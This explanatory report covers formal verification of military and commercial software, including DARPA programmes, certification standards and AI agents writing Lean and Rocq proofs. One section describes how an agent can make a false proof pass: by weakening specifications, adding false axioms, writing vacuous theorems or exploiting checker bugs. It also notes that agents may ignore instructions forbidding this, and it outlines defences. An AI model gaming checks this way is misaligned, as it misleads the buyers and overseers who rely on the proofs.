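DARPA states that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". It also says that red-team exercises during the programme identified weaknesses that engineers could then fix, so the claim presumably applies to the finished software. The claim is also based on very few attacks, five if the camera test, the flight and the DEF CON challenge each count as one. Suppose each attack had the same independent chance p of succeeding. All five would fail with probability (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 45%. Five failed attacks therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a 40% chance of success per attack. The model is crude, since the attacks differed in length and target, but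 it shows that the unbroken record alone is weak evidence of security. A test helicopter also attracts far fewer determined attackers than a weapon in service.

The camera test is more persuasive because a theorem and an experiment support each other. The theorem covers every program the attackers could have run in the partition, including those they never thought of. The attack tested assumptions behind the theorem, such as those about the hardware and the system's configuration.

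Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the result unusual because experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in. That is a fair reason to take it seriously, but the blue team replaced most of the code, split the system into partitions and added verified components at the same time, and DARPA compared the outcome only with the original software. With the same time and money, conventional engineers might also have kept the red team out by partitioning the helicopter's software on an unverified kernel, but nobody tried this.

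DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It counts both applications as successes but gives no numbers for either.

### INSPECTA: from a system model to running code

Specialists did the work in HACMS. PROVERS asks whether the engineers who already build military products can do it with better tools. The Collins team's project, INSPECTA, is meant to link every stage from the first design model to the kernel. Hardin (2025), in *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation*, describes the chain, which runs roughly as follows:

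1. Engineers model the system in SysML v2, a standard design language. They give each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs.
2. A tool called AGREE checks that the guarantees of each component satisfy the assumptions of the next one.
3. Another tool, HAMR, generates the code that connects the components. It also produces an empty Rust shell for each component, with the contract translated for a verifier called Verus.
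4. An engineer fills in the shell, and Verus uses an SMT solver to check the code against the contract.
5. The components run on seL4, which keeps them apart.

A planner might tell a drone's autopilot how steeply to bank. If the planner guarantees an angle between −30 and 30 degrees and the autopilot assumes one between −45 and 45, AGREE accepts the model because the first range lies inside the second. If someone later changes the planner's guarantee to 60 degrees, AGREE rejects the model before anybody has written the code. Verus checks that the planner's Rust code keeps the angle within 30 degrees. Without seL4, a faulty program elsewhere could overwrite the angle in memory, and neither check would provide much assurance.

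This division of labour might make the method affordable, because engineers can check one component at a time, and a change to the planner's code needs no new proof about the autopilot as long as the contract stays the same. The chain still has weaknesses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to make Verus's solver less fragile, and Hardin's diagram puts the word "verified" in brackets before "compiler", which suggests that step is unsettled. The contracts can also be too weak, since every tool in the chain will accept 30 degrees even if that is unsafe at low speed.

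Collins ran its first demonstration on the restricted platform in 2025, using RapidEdge, software that lets several drones carry out a mission together with little help from an operator. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the team ran RapidEdge unchanged in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. The virtual machine ran on a real development board connected to a simulator that simulated the aircraft and their payloads. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, and the flight behaviour matched that of an earlier flight demonstration.

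A company can therefore move existing mission software onto a verified kernel without rewriting it, which matters to a government with a lot of old code. The security gain at this stage was modest, though, because Collins ran only one virtual machine on seL4, and the board had no others to protect from it. RapidEdge needs several processor cores to perform well, and seL4's support for them was unfinished. Two RapidEdge applications did not fit on a single core, so Collins left them in the simulator.

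RapidEdge and the Linux system beneath it also remained unverified. The kernel limits what they can reach and gives them only one outside interface, but an attacker who took control of RapidEdge could still send bad commands through it. Collins plans to add a firewall and a behaviour monitor, which could block some of these commands. Cofer listed a demonstration of the INSPECTA tools themselves as future work, so the 2025 exercise tested the last link of the chain, not the contracts or the Rust proofs. He reported no red-team attack on the demonstrated system.

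Little has come out since then. CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), the agenda of a July workshop at a leading verification conference, includes an abstract by Cofer. It says that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adopting formal methods and describes the project's aims, but gives no new measurements. According to the published schedule, Cofer's team entered its final phase, which is meant for developers without formal-methods training, only in September 2026, so the programme's main question is still open.

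### What BAE's engineers accepted and refused

The Collins chain begins with a system model, and engineers write new components to fit it. At BAE's FAST Labs, Li and colleagues instead worked on electronic-warfare software that already existed in C++. Only limited models of it were available, and the team found no tool that could produce SysML models from the code, which ruled out most model checking.

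The team surveyed 13 tools with some formal basis and evaluated six of them, using Cppcheck as an ordinary tool for comparison. Finding out what each tool could do took a lot of work because the documentation was often incomplete and developers used different names for the same fault. The paper's text lists IKOS as detecting deadlocks and race conditions, but its summary table lists Infer as detecting them and IKOS as detecting neither.

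The engineers were most interested in tools they could run on the code without modifying it. BAE already ran unit tests and commercial scanners on every change, and these tools could be used the same way, although some took hours. No single tool covered every fault on the team's list, but a combination did. Together, the tools produced more than 160,000 reports. About 40,000 concerned library code that BAE's engineers had not written, and some of the reports were false.

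The engineers refused to learn annotation languages partly because they were used to thinking in test cases and were confused by Frama-Clang's notation, which has terms with no C++ equivalent, such as a list of the memory that a function may change. They also judged that annotating a large codebase would take too long. Even the seven lines of annotation on the short summing loop proved very little, because the postcondition required only that the result be greater than 0, so a loop that returned 44 instead of 45 would have met it.

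The annotation tools also had trouble with common library functions, including `std::min`, which returns the smaller of two values. Li and colleagues suggest letting engineers assume that such functions are correct and recording the assumption, much as AWS does in its list of caveats.

The team could not meet one request from the engineers, who found parsers hard to debug and wanted a tool that would check an existing parser against a specification. The team found several tools that generate correct parsers from scratch, but none that could check the parser BAE already had. Despite DARPA's investment in parsers, a company with old code would have had to replace its parser to benefit.

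The report is valuable because DARPA funded the work and wants the tools to spread, so its writers had little reason to make them look bad. However, it covers only one team's experience and has no formal user study. It also doesn't include how many of the 160,000 warnings pointed to real faults, so readers can't tell from it whether the tools made the software safer. The team planned to try the tools next on a benchmark with known bugs, which would at least let them count the bugs each tool finds and misses.

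### The missing comparisons

None of these projects has published how often its verified software fails in service, which a buyer would want to know. A useful estimate would need far more operating time than a demonstration provides. If a system runs for T hours without failing, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/T per hour. To show fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet would have to run for 300,000 hours without a failure, for example 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each with the same software. Tokeneer's simulated year of use amounts to fewer than 9,000 hours.

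The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because attackers adapt and share what they learn. They can also bypass the verified part, for example by logging in with a stolen password, which even a perfect kernel would not stop. Cofer quotes a report by US government auditors in which testers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications.

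No one has compared proof with equal spending on other methods. Barnes and colleagues claimed that Praxis's method cost less per line than traditional development, but they took the traditional figures from other work, and no second team built the same entry station by traditional methods. The project's budget was 260 person-days, so the NSA could have afforded a second team. It could have given both teams the same requirements, introduced the same change halfway through and had SPRE test both versions. A second version of the Little Bird's software would have cost far more.

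The requirement changes planned in DARPA's PROVERS program offer a cheaper way to compare formal verification with conventional methods. For some of those changes, a second group of engineers could spend the same number of hours on tests, code review and fuzzing, and the red team could attack both versions without knowing which was which. DARPA's published plans do not include a second group.

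## Turning proofs into procurement and certification requirements

A successful demonstration doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some of DARPA's tools had reached established Pentagon acquisition programmes but adoption had been limited. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office behind the tools, blamed "learned helplessness" among officials who had come to see software flaws as unavoidable. Contractors would have a stronger reason to use proofs if their contracts required them or if a regulator accepted them in place of mandatory tests.

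### The Senate directive and the Pentagon's draft

In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Secretary of Defense to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production across the department. The directive is in Senate Report 119-39, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which accompanied the annual defence bill. The committee had approved the bill by 26 votes to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Language in a committee report is not law, though departments rarely ignore the committees that authorise their spending. The directive requires only a strategy, so it does not oblige any programme office to buy a proof.

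Shull presented the Pentagon's draft answer on 11 May 2026, in slides marked "pre-decisional". It divides the work into three areas:

- Costs and benefits: collect evidence from real acquisitions and define measures that compare formal methods with other approaches to security.
- Integration: fit the tools into the automated pipelines that build and test defence software, and write a guide to good practice.
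- Industry: find incentives for contractors, and deliverables precise enough to put in a contract.

The draft claims over 20 successful transitions of DARPA technology to acquisition programmes, but it does not name them or define "transition", so the term could cover anything from a trial to software in daily use. The favourable 2025 assessment came from the Pentagon's own acquisition office. Better evidence should come from pilot projects that run until 2028.

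In the first of these pilots, the Air Force is retrofitting the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, with new software, according to CSIAC's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity*. MeriTalk's *DARPA Accelerating Math-Based Code-Checking Program* reports that each pilot lasts about 24 months. DARPA and the armed services share the cost and will record the time, money and expertise each project needs, and DARPA is offering to fund red-team attacks before and after the retrofit. The Reaper is a good choice because most military software already exists, and proof is hardest in retrofits. But, as with the HACMS helicopter, a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what conventional methods could have achieved.

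Shull ended by asking his audience how the Pentagon would describe the requirements for a "cyber resiliency block upgrade" to a system, and how it would know whether the work had succeeded. The draft's most concrete answer so far is a five-level scale.

### The five levels on a drone radio

The scale lets a programme start with cheap, mostly automatic methods and move up where the need justifies the cost. One example is a radio that receives commands for a small drone. Each packet contains a length n, a payload of n bytes, a counter, and an authentication code that only a holder of the secret key can compute. The radio copies the payload into a 256-byte buffer and passes valid commands to the autopilot. The draft names a deliverable for each level but no checks, so the checks in the last column are only suggestions.

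| Level | What the contractor delivers | How an official could check it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A map of the radio's parts and connections that a tool extracts from the code | Rerun the tool and compare the map with the design and the hardware |
| L2 | A description of every valid input at every interface | Generate good and bad packets from the description and send them to the radio |
| L3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole radio | Rerun the analysis and read the list of code it leaves out |
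| L4 | A model of the radio, with proofs of stated properties | Rerun the proofs and have an expert read the properties |
| L5 | A specification of everything the radio should do, with proofs of security against a defined attacker | Repeat the L4 checks, commission an outside review of the specification and hire a red team |

The L1 map might reveal a maintenance port that is missing from the design documents. The map shows the official which interfaces the L2 description has to cover, but it doesn't prove anything about how the radio behaves.

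At L2, the description would limit n to 256. If the length field has two bytes, an attacker can still send a packet with 300 in that field. The description makes this packet invalid, but it doesn't force the radio to reject it. The official can test the radio with a few such packets, or the contract can require a parser generated from the description by a tool such as Daedalus or EverParse. DARPA attributes nearly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a widely used public database to parsers. If that is even roughly right, a generated parser would be among the best purchases on the scale.

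An L3 certificate would establish that the radio never writes the 300 bytes into its 256-byte buffer. If the copying routine is safe only when its caller supplies a large enough buffer, a certificate for that module would state the condition, and a certificate for the whole radio would have to show that every caller meets it. Shull's slide summarizes L3 as "No data corruption, no data leakage". This overstates the guarantee, because a memory-safe radio can still transmit its secret key if a programmer mistakenly wrote code to send it.

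At L4, the contractor might prove that the radio passes on a command only if its authentication code is genuine and its counter is higher than the last one accepted. If an attacker records a "return home" command with counter 41 and replays it after the radio has accepted counter 57, the radio ignores it. If the contractor had proved only that the authentication code must be genuine, a radio that obeyed the replayed command would still satisfy the theorem, and the work would still count as L4.

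Even the full property allows a serious fault. At 50 packets a second, a 16-bit counter reaches its maximum after about 22 minutes and returns to zero. The radio then rejects every command, because no counter value can exceed the last one accepted. The L4 theorem still holds, because a radio that rejects every command also rejects forged and replayed ones.

An L5 specification would also state which commands the radio must accept, so the proof would fail until the engineers fixed the counter. A 32-bit counter would last about 2.7 years at the same rate. The security proof would depend on a threat model, for example an attacker who can record, alter and send packets but does not have the key. That model leaves out jamming, which could cut the link without invalidating any theorem. An official can rerun the L5 proofs without special training, but judging whether the threat model fits the mission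 takes someone who knows both radios and formal methods.

### What has followed

The levels are not yet a requirement. DARPA's *RFI* (2026), a request for information titled "Levels of Resilience Through Formal Methods", appeared a week before Shull's talk. The agency sought tools and practices for graduated levels of assurance that suit a system's mission, cost and lifetime. Replies were due by 12 June. DARPA does not appear to have since published a summary of them or a solicitation that uses the levels.

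DARPA has gone a little further with its own research contracts. Its *Request for Information*, which closed in February 2025, invited comments on a draft guide for bidders. Where appropriate, future bidders will have to submit a plan for designing and delivering a resilient system. This requirement makes them think about assurance before work begins, but it applies only to research proposals and does not require a proof.

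Congress has continued to ask for reports. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments for its June 2026 session on the next defence bill, includes requests for a report on how the Pentagon verifies code and modernises old software, and for a plan to reduce memory errors. Both would be due on 1 March 2027 if the final committee report includes the requests. Neither request would require a contractor to prove anything. MeriTalk reported that the House and Senate committees approved their versions of the bill that June.

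A defence system also needs an authorisation to operate before it can fully enter service, and proofs currently do little to help it get one. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), the authorisation process focuses on whether a system has the right security features and whether its users follow practices such as reviewing audit logs. Officials could therefore treat two radios with the same encryption much the same, even if only one had L5 proofs. The Reaper pilot aims to speed up authorisation, so it may show whether officials will give credit for better evidence.

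### How proof earns credit in aviation

Civil aviation already has a procedure for using proofs in certification. In December 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives. Regulators accept compliance as evidence that the software is fit for certification.

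Under the ordinary procedure, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough here, one with both conditions true and one for each condition with only that condition false. A large program has thousands of such decisions, and engineers have to write, run and maintain tests for all of them.

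DO-333 lets a company replace some of this testing with proof. The company must show that its formal notation has a precise meaning and that its method is sound, and it must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the company also needs evidence that the proven property still holds in the compiled code. The company must still run tests on the real hardware.

A proof about the landing-gear warning covers every combination of conditions, which removes the need to measure which combinations the tests covered. But that measurement also helps find code that no requirement explains. If a programmer left in a branch that resets the aircraft's clock, the proof about the warning could still succeed. DO-333 therefore requires separate evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unexplained code.

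The company must also show that the proof tool can be trusted, a process called tool qualification. The rules are in a separate document, DO-330, and are strictest for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A proof tool can usually only miss an error, so its requirements are lighter, but they rise at levels A and B if the company uses the tool's results to justify dropping another check. In either case, the company has to define what the tool must do on that project and test that it does it. The simulated approvals that NASA commissioned were meant to show tool makers what qualification involves.

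Airbus received certification credit for proofs before DO-333 existed. For part of the most critical software on its A380 airliner, its engineers wrote each C function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions. They then proved that the functions met them using Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission. These proofs replaced tests of the individual functions. The authorities agreed to this under the older DO-178B, which allowed alternative methods with their approval, and the A380 received its type certificate in December 2006.

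Such credit would make proof worth buying even for the company in Dodds's story, which cared about compliance tests, not correctness. AdaCore, which sells proof tools, reports that formal methods can cut testing costs. That is plausible where the regulator gives credit, but without it the company has to pay for both the proof and the tests.

The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, released in April 2013, records views of formal methods in American aerospace soon after DO-333 appeared. Researchers interviewed 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Galois, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Eighteen said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years, and two said it had fallen. The researchers chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods, so the industry as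 a whole was probably less keen.

Lack of education was the most common complaint. Seven responses were that decision makers saw no advantage in formal analysis over testing, five that the analysis cost too much or was too risky, and four that it lacked certification credit. DO-333 already offered a way to get that credit, which suggests that a rule does little until companies and regulators have practice using it. The researchers concluded that a decision by senior leaders could overcome most of the barriers. More than a decade later, BAE's engineers gave similar reasons for refusing annotation languages, so either few leaders have made that decision or it is not enough.

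### Common Criteria

Under the Common Criteria, the standard that the NSA chose for Tokeneer, the developer states the product's security claims in a document called a security target. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. In recent versions of the standard, the sixth of the seven levels requires a formal model of the security policy. The seventh adds a formal specification of the product's functions, a formal high-level design, and a proof that the two correspond. The evaluators must also attack the product with considerable skill and resources.

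Even level 7 does not require a proof that the source code implements the design, so seL4's proofs go further in this respect. But the evaluation covers risks that seL4's proofs do not, such as tampering during development or delivery. A buyer still has to read the security target, because a level 7 certificate does not cover threats the developer left out of that document.

Certifying a product at the highest level, level 7, brings little commercial benefit. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, countries generally recognise one another's certificates only up to level 2, or level 4 for some agreed types of product. The US scheme now evaluates products against standard profiles and no longer requires high levels. A company that paid for a level 7 evaluation might therefore gain few customers outside the country that issued the certificate.

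### Should governments make proof compulsory?

Four responses in the aerospace survey called for new contracts to require formal methods. The argument for this is that defence software has exploitable flaws, that proof can remove them, that contractors won't use proof voluntarily, and that the benefits exceed the costs. The argument also depends on officials being able to tell a useful proof from a useless one.

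DARPA's red team took over the original helicopter so easily that few people would dispute the flaws. Whether proof can remove them depends on the system. DARPA claims that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all existing and future defence systems. The National Academies committee is more cautious, finding that formal methods work best when engineers design the software with proof in mind and help little once nobody remembers what old code is supposed to do.

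The committee has strong evidence for requiring proofs of new, well-defined components. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Researchers tested it and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs, using about six years of processor time on CompCert alone. They found hundreds of bugs in the ordinary compilers and only a handful in CompCert, all in a part that had no proof at the time. These results don't justify requiring proofs for every old system, where L1 and L2 are a more realistic start.

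Some companies use proof without a mandate. AWS runs a program more than a billion times a second to decide who may access its customers' data. It replaced that program with a verified version that is three times as fast. Its engineers wanted to change the program quickly without breaking anything, and the proofs let them. But AWS runs the service and keeps the savings, whereas a defence contractor may have no way to profit from better software after delivery. The claim that contractors need pressure to use proof is therefore stronger in defence than elsewhere.

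Governments could also use incentives instead of a mandate. Google gave its teams faster security reviews if they used a common access-control library, and extra reviews if they wrote their own. The Pentagon could similarly offer faster authorisation for systems with good proofs. The National Academies committee recommends strong incentives for formal methods in highly critical components, but does not recommend a general requirement.

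The labor required is the most serious objection to a broad mandate. At seL4's pace, proving a million lines of code fully correct would take about 2,300 person-years, and the country may have fewer than 1,000 proof specialists. Proving only the most critical 20,000 lines would take about 46 person-years, close to what Galois can supply in a year.

Verifying weaker properties or code in restricted languages costs much less. Altran wrote iFACTS, a British air traffic system of 250,000 lines, in SPARK, whose tools proved more than 150,000 conditions in about three hours. AI may cut costs further, as Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries suggest. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines. Prices may therefore be very different when the Pentagon's pilot projects finish in 2028, which is a reason not to fix a broad requirement now.

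Cheaper proofs would do less to relieve the shortage of people who can judge them. The National Academies committee wants acquisition staff to learn how to specify levels of assurance and evaluate the evidence, and proposes placing DARPA-funded formal-methods engineers in a few programmes. These engineers would choose suitable components and build them, so the programmes would not have to recruit their own specialists. If a mandate came before such people were in place, officials would check that a proof exists without knowing whether it matters.

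Contractors could then comply without making anything safer. A radio maker could prove that every accepted command is authentic, leave replayed commands out of the proof, and still collect its L4 payment. Small firms would also have to do the paperwork. The draft language from the House Armed Services Committee already expresses concern that the costs of CMMC, a scheme in which outside assessors certify contractors' cybersecurity, may drive small companies out of defence work.

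A contract can prevent some of this by naming the property to prove and the assumptions the contractor may make, instead of just requiring "formal methods". For the radio, it could demand proof that no forged or replayed command reaches the autopilot and that every fresh, genuine one does. The government would need an expert to write that clause before inviting bids. It can afford to require such proofs now for new parsers, cryptography and the few components that isolate others from each other, where suppliers have already shown that proof works. There is not yet enough evidence on cost to justify requiring proof for whole weapon systems.

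## AI systems that write the proofs

Once a buyer and a contractor have agreed on a property, someone has to prove it. Until recently that took a specialist months or years. Language models now do much of this work, and their largest results have grown from a few thousand lines of proof to many millions in little more than a year.

### Cheap guesses and a strict checker

Language models often write things that look right but are wrong. This matters less for proofs than for most other work, because a proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow. Dodds's description of an untrusted guesser attached to a trusted checker fits an AI agent well. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs, so it can write a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account of his own trial in 2025, Dodds suggests that agents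 do well at proof partly because Lean's strictness, though tiring for people, gives an agent detailed feedback.

If a model finds a valid proof of a small result in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Failed attempts waste only computing time, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still be a useful prover.

Making many attempts can also work against the buyer. A false claim has no valid proof, so an attempt to prove it can succeed only by getting around the check. If one attempt in a million does this by accident, a system that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of "proving" the false claim. A human prover would make too few attempts to be likely to find such a rare gap.

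### How a passing proof can mislead

The old midpoint formula, (a + b)/2 in 32-bit arithmetic, does not always give a result between a and b. An agent under instructions to prove that it does could still make the check pass in four ways:

- It could weaken the specification. If it deletes a ≤ m and leaves only m ≤ b, the faulty formula passes for every permitted input. When the sum fits, m is at most b, and when the sum wraps round, m is negative.
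- It could add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom "a + b never exceeds 2^31 − 1" is false at a = b = 2^30, and from a false axiom an agent can prove anything, including 0 = 1.
- It could prove a vacuous theorem, one that covers no inputs. The precondition a + b > 2^31 − 1 looks like a way to treat large inputs separately. But no sum in 32-bit arithmetic can exceed the largest 32-bit number, so no input meets the condition and the theorem holds for every function, right or wrong.
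- It could hit a bug in the checker, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did in July 2026.

The Ethereum Foundation describes a subtler problem with Lean, which translates what the user typed into a simpler language before its kernel checks it. A fault in the translator can lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one the user meant, though it can't make the kernel accept a contradiction.

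Tool builders have started to block these routes. *Maestro* (2026) divides proof work among several agents, and its instructions forbid the coding agent to edit the specification or the theorem. They also forbid shortcuts such as `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof, and `implemented_by`, which makes the computer run code other than the code in the theorem. An agent might not follow its instructions, so a separate program should compare the final theorem with the approved one and list every axiom the proof used. To catch a vacuous theorem, an engineer can use an SMT solver to search for an input that meets the precondition.

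Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that a comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A new flight controller has no such library entry, so the comparison is only as good as the specification that somebody read and approved beforehand.

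Checker bugs are rarer, but more now depends on avoiding them. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a researcher at Anthropic published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, which the article presents as reassuring because two versions are unlikely to share a bug. That is true of most bugs, but the false Collatz disproof got past both Lean's own kernel and an independent one.

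### From single theorems to whole projects

PEARLS and REVERSER were early attempts to use machine learning for proof. Researchers built specialized models that could often prove a single theorem. Dodds tried a couple of them in 2025 and got little help, because proving single theorems was only a small part of his work in Lean. For instance, he might find that a theorem was false because of how he had represented some data, and then have to choose another representation and rewrite the definitions and proofs that used the old one.

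Dodds had more success with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, which he used to formalise a paper on concurrent programs that he had co-written in 2009. The agent drew up a plan, and Dodds directed it through each stage, writing almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, roughly half of them proofs.

The agent occasionally completed a large task at the first attempt. More often it needed at least one more round with Dodds, and fairly often it got stuck and tried the same thing repeatedly. The worst mistakes were conceptual ones that caused no error message. The agent wrote its mistaken idea into the comments and treated them as fact in later runs. Dodds needed his own expertise to correct these mistakes, and he thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

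He also trusted the result less than an expert's work. He didn't doubt the proofs, which Lean had checked. But at least half of the code was definitions, and Lean can't check whether a definition matches the paper's intended meaning.

Later projects needed much less supervision. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. That amount pays for a few minutes of an expert's time, whereas the original proof of seL4, a kernel written in C, took about half a working day per line. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a kernel in C is harder to verify than cryptographic code in Rust. The estimate also varies with the model used, so it probably covers the price of running the agents but not the salaries of the people who wrote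 the specifications.

Anthropic's Fermat proof shows that coordinating agents becomes a problem when a proof grows from a few thousand lines to millions. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies so that an agent can see what to attempt next. The platform did part of the job that Dodds had done as "project manager". TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the run produced 13 million lines in 11 days and proved about 30,300 theorems along the way.

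These agents had a finished human proof to follow. Engineers who port verified software have a similar advantage, but a government that wants to verify its own radio has no existing proof to copy. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with coding agents working in parallel. CompCert's original developers took years, but they had to invent the proof. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation of 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. The firm's software generated the specification of each translation from the original text, and models completed 97% of the translations with proofs.

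### Anthropic and Theorem: 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a program-verification company, published the largest attempt so far on ordinary software. Smith notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's open-source fuzzing project. They were a hard test for a bug-finding method because fuzzers had already searched them, in some cases for years. They were also convenient because each came with fuzz harnesses.

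РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, describes the method. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Claude turns a fuzz harness into a formal specification of one entry point, a place where outside data enters the library.
2. A compiler produces machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.
3. Claude writes a proof about that machine code.
4. Rocq checks the proof against the specification.
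5. If the code has a bug, Claude repairs it and writes a new proof for the repaired version.

The theorems cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. Each states that the entry point will not crash on any input that meets the conditions in its specification, whereas a fuzzer could only test a sample of those inputs. The theorems don't establish that the libraries work correctly. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input could still have such a theorem, because it would never crash.

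The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but the average is roughly 750,000 per entry point, so some must be very long. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq has checked them. A reviewer who wants to know what the work guarantees would instead read the 239 specifications and the models of the processor and the operating system.

The study found hundreds of bugs. In one, a counter used during decompression could drop below zero. Suppose a program has 3 bytes of space left and subtracts 5. An unsigned 32-bit counter can't hold −2, so it wraps round to 4,294,967,294. The program then behaves as if it had four gigabytes of space and writes past the end of its memory.

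Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs because they can run many more tests per second with small ones. A proof has to cover the large input even if nobody thought to test it. The study also found an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files. The logic error might not have caused a crash, so the work sometimes exposed problems outside the scope of the theorems.

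Because the proofs are about machine code, a buyer doesn't have to trust the compiler, as they would with most proofs about source code. They do have to trust the formal model of RISC-V and a model of Linux. The theorems cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. Most servers, phones and military computers use other processors, for which a compiler would produce different machine code. A proof for RISC-V is good evidence that the same C source won't crash in the same way on an Arm chip, but it doesn't prove this.

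Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee holds only for the stated property, inputs and assumptions. According to РБК-Україна, the company expects better models and reuse of proofs to make verification much cheaper, but the report gives no price. A buyer would want to know the price and on how many entry points Claude tried and failed. Anthropic sells the model and Theorem sells verification, so both gain from a good result. Anybody with Rocq, the proofs and enough computing time can check that the theorems hold, but nobody can tell from a list of successes how often a new customer should expect verification to succeed.

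### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind chose a harder kind of property and a single program. Signal is a messaging app, and other apps, including WhatsApp, also use its encryption protocol. In November 2026 Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported proofs about `libsignal`, the reference implementation, in machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. They proved four properties:

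- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the secret that two people agree on when they first make contact.
- Authentication: each person is really talking to the other and not to an impostor.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a temporary break-in, later messages become private again.

Signal gets the last two by changing keys constantly. In a simplified version, each new key is the output of a one-way function applied to the previous key. A thief who steals the tenth key can't work backwards to the ninth, which gives forward secrecy. But he can compute the eleventh, so both phones must also regularly mix in a fresh secret he hasn't seen.

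If a programmer forgets that last step, both phones skip it, so they still agree on every key, the messages arrive, and an ordinary test passes. The design is still secure, but a thief can read every message from the tenth on. A proof about the design would miss this mistake, but an attempt to prove that the compiled program has post-compromise security would fail.

DeepMind's proof has two parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the protocol's rules provide the security properties, and about 5.3 million show that the compiled program follows the rules. People worked with the models on the specifications, and agents running on DeepMind's Gemini then searched for the proofs. According to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware), agents also wrote the first definitions of the Arm instructions, memory and system calls.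 The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not weaken the theorem unnoticed. The agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

Line counts like these are a poor measure of achievement. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, gives "over three million lines" in its summary, less than half the figure in the paper. The cryptographic proofs in Rust were also wordier than human ones, so a higher count may just mean that the agents wrote wordier proofs.

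The project took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that such work historically took expert teams years. However, UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier formal verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. It also reports that DeepMind did the work for free and didn't disclose what it had cost.

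The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. That is good news for Signal's users, but specifications too weak to exclude anything would have given the same result. DeepMind addressed this by putting two old bugs back into the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered program was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to verify the program, because a prover may also fail on correct code. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team already knew about both. A government could ask for the same test with bugs chosen by someone outside the project.

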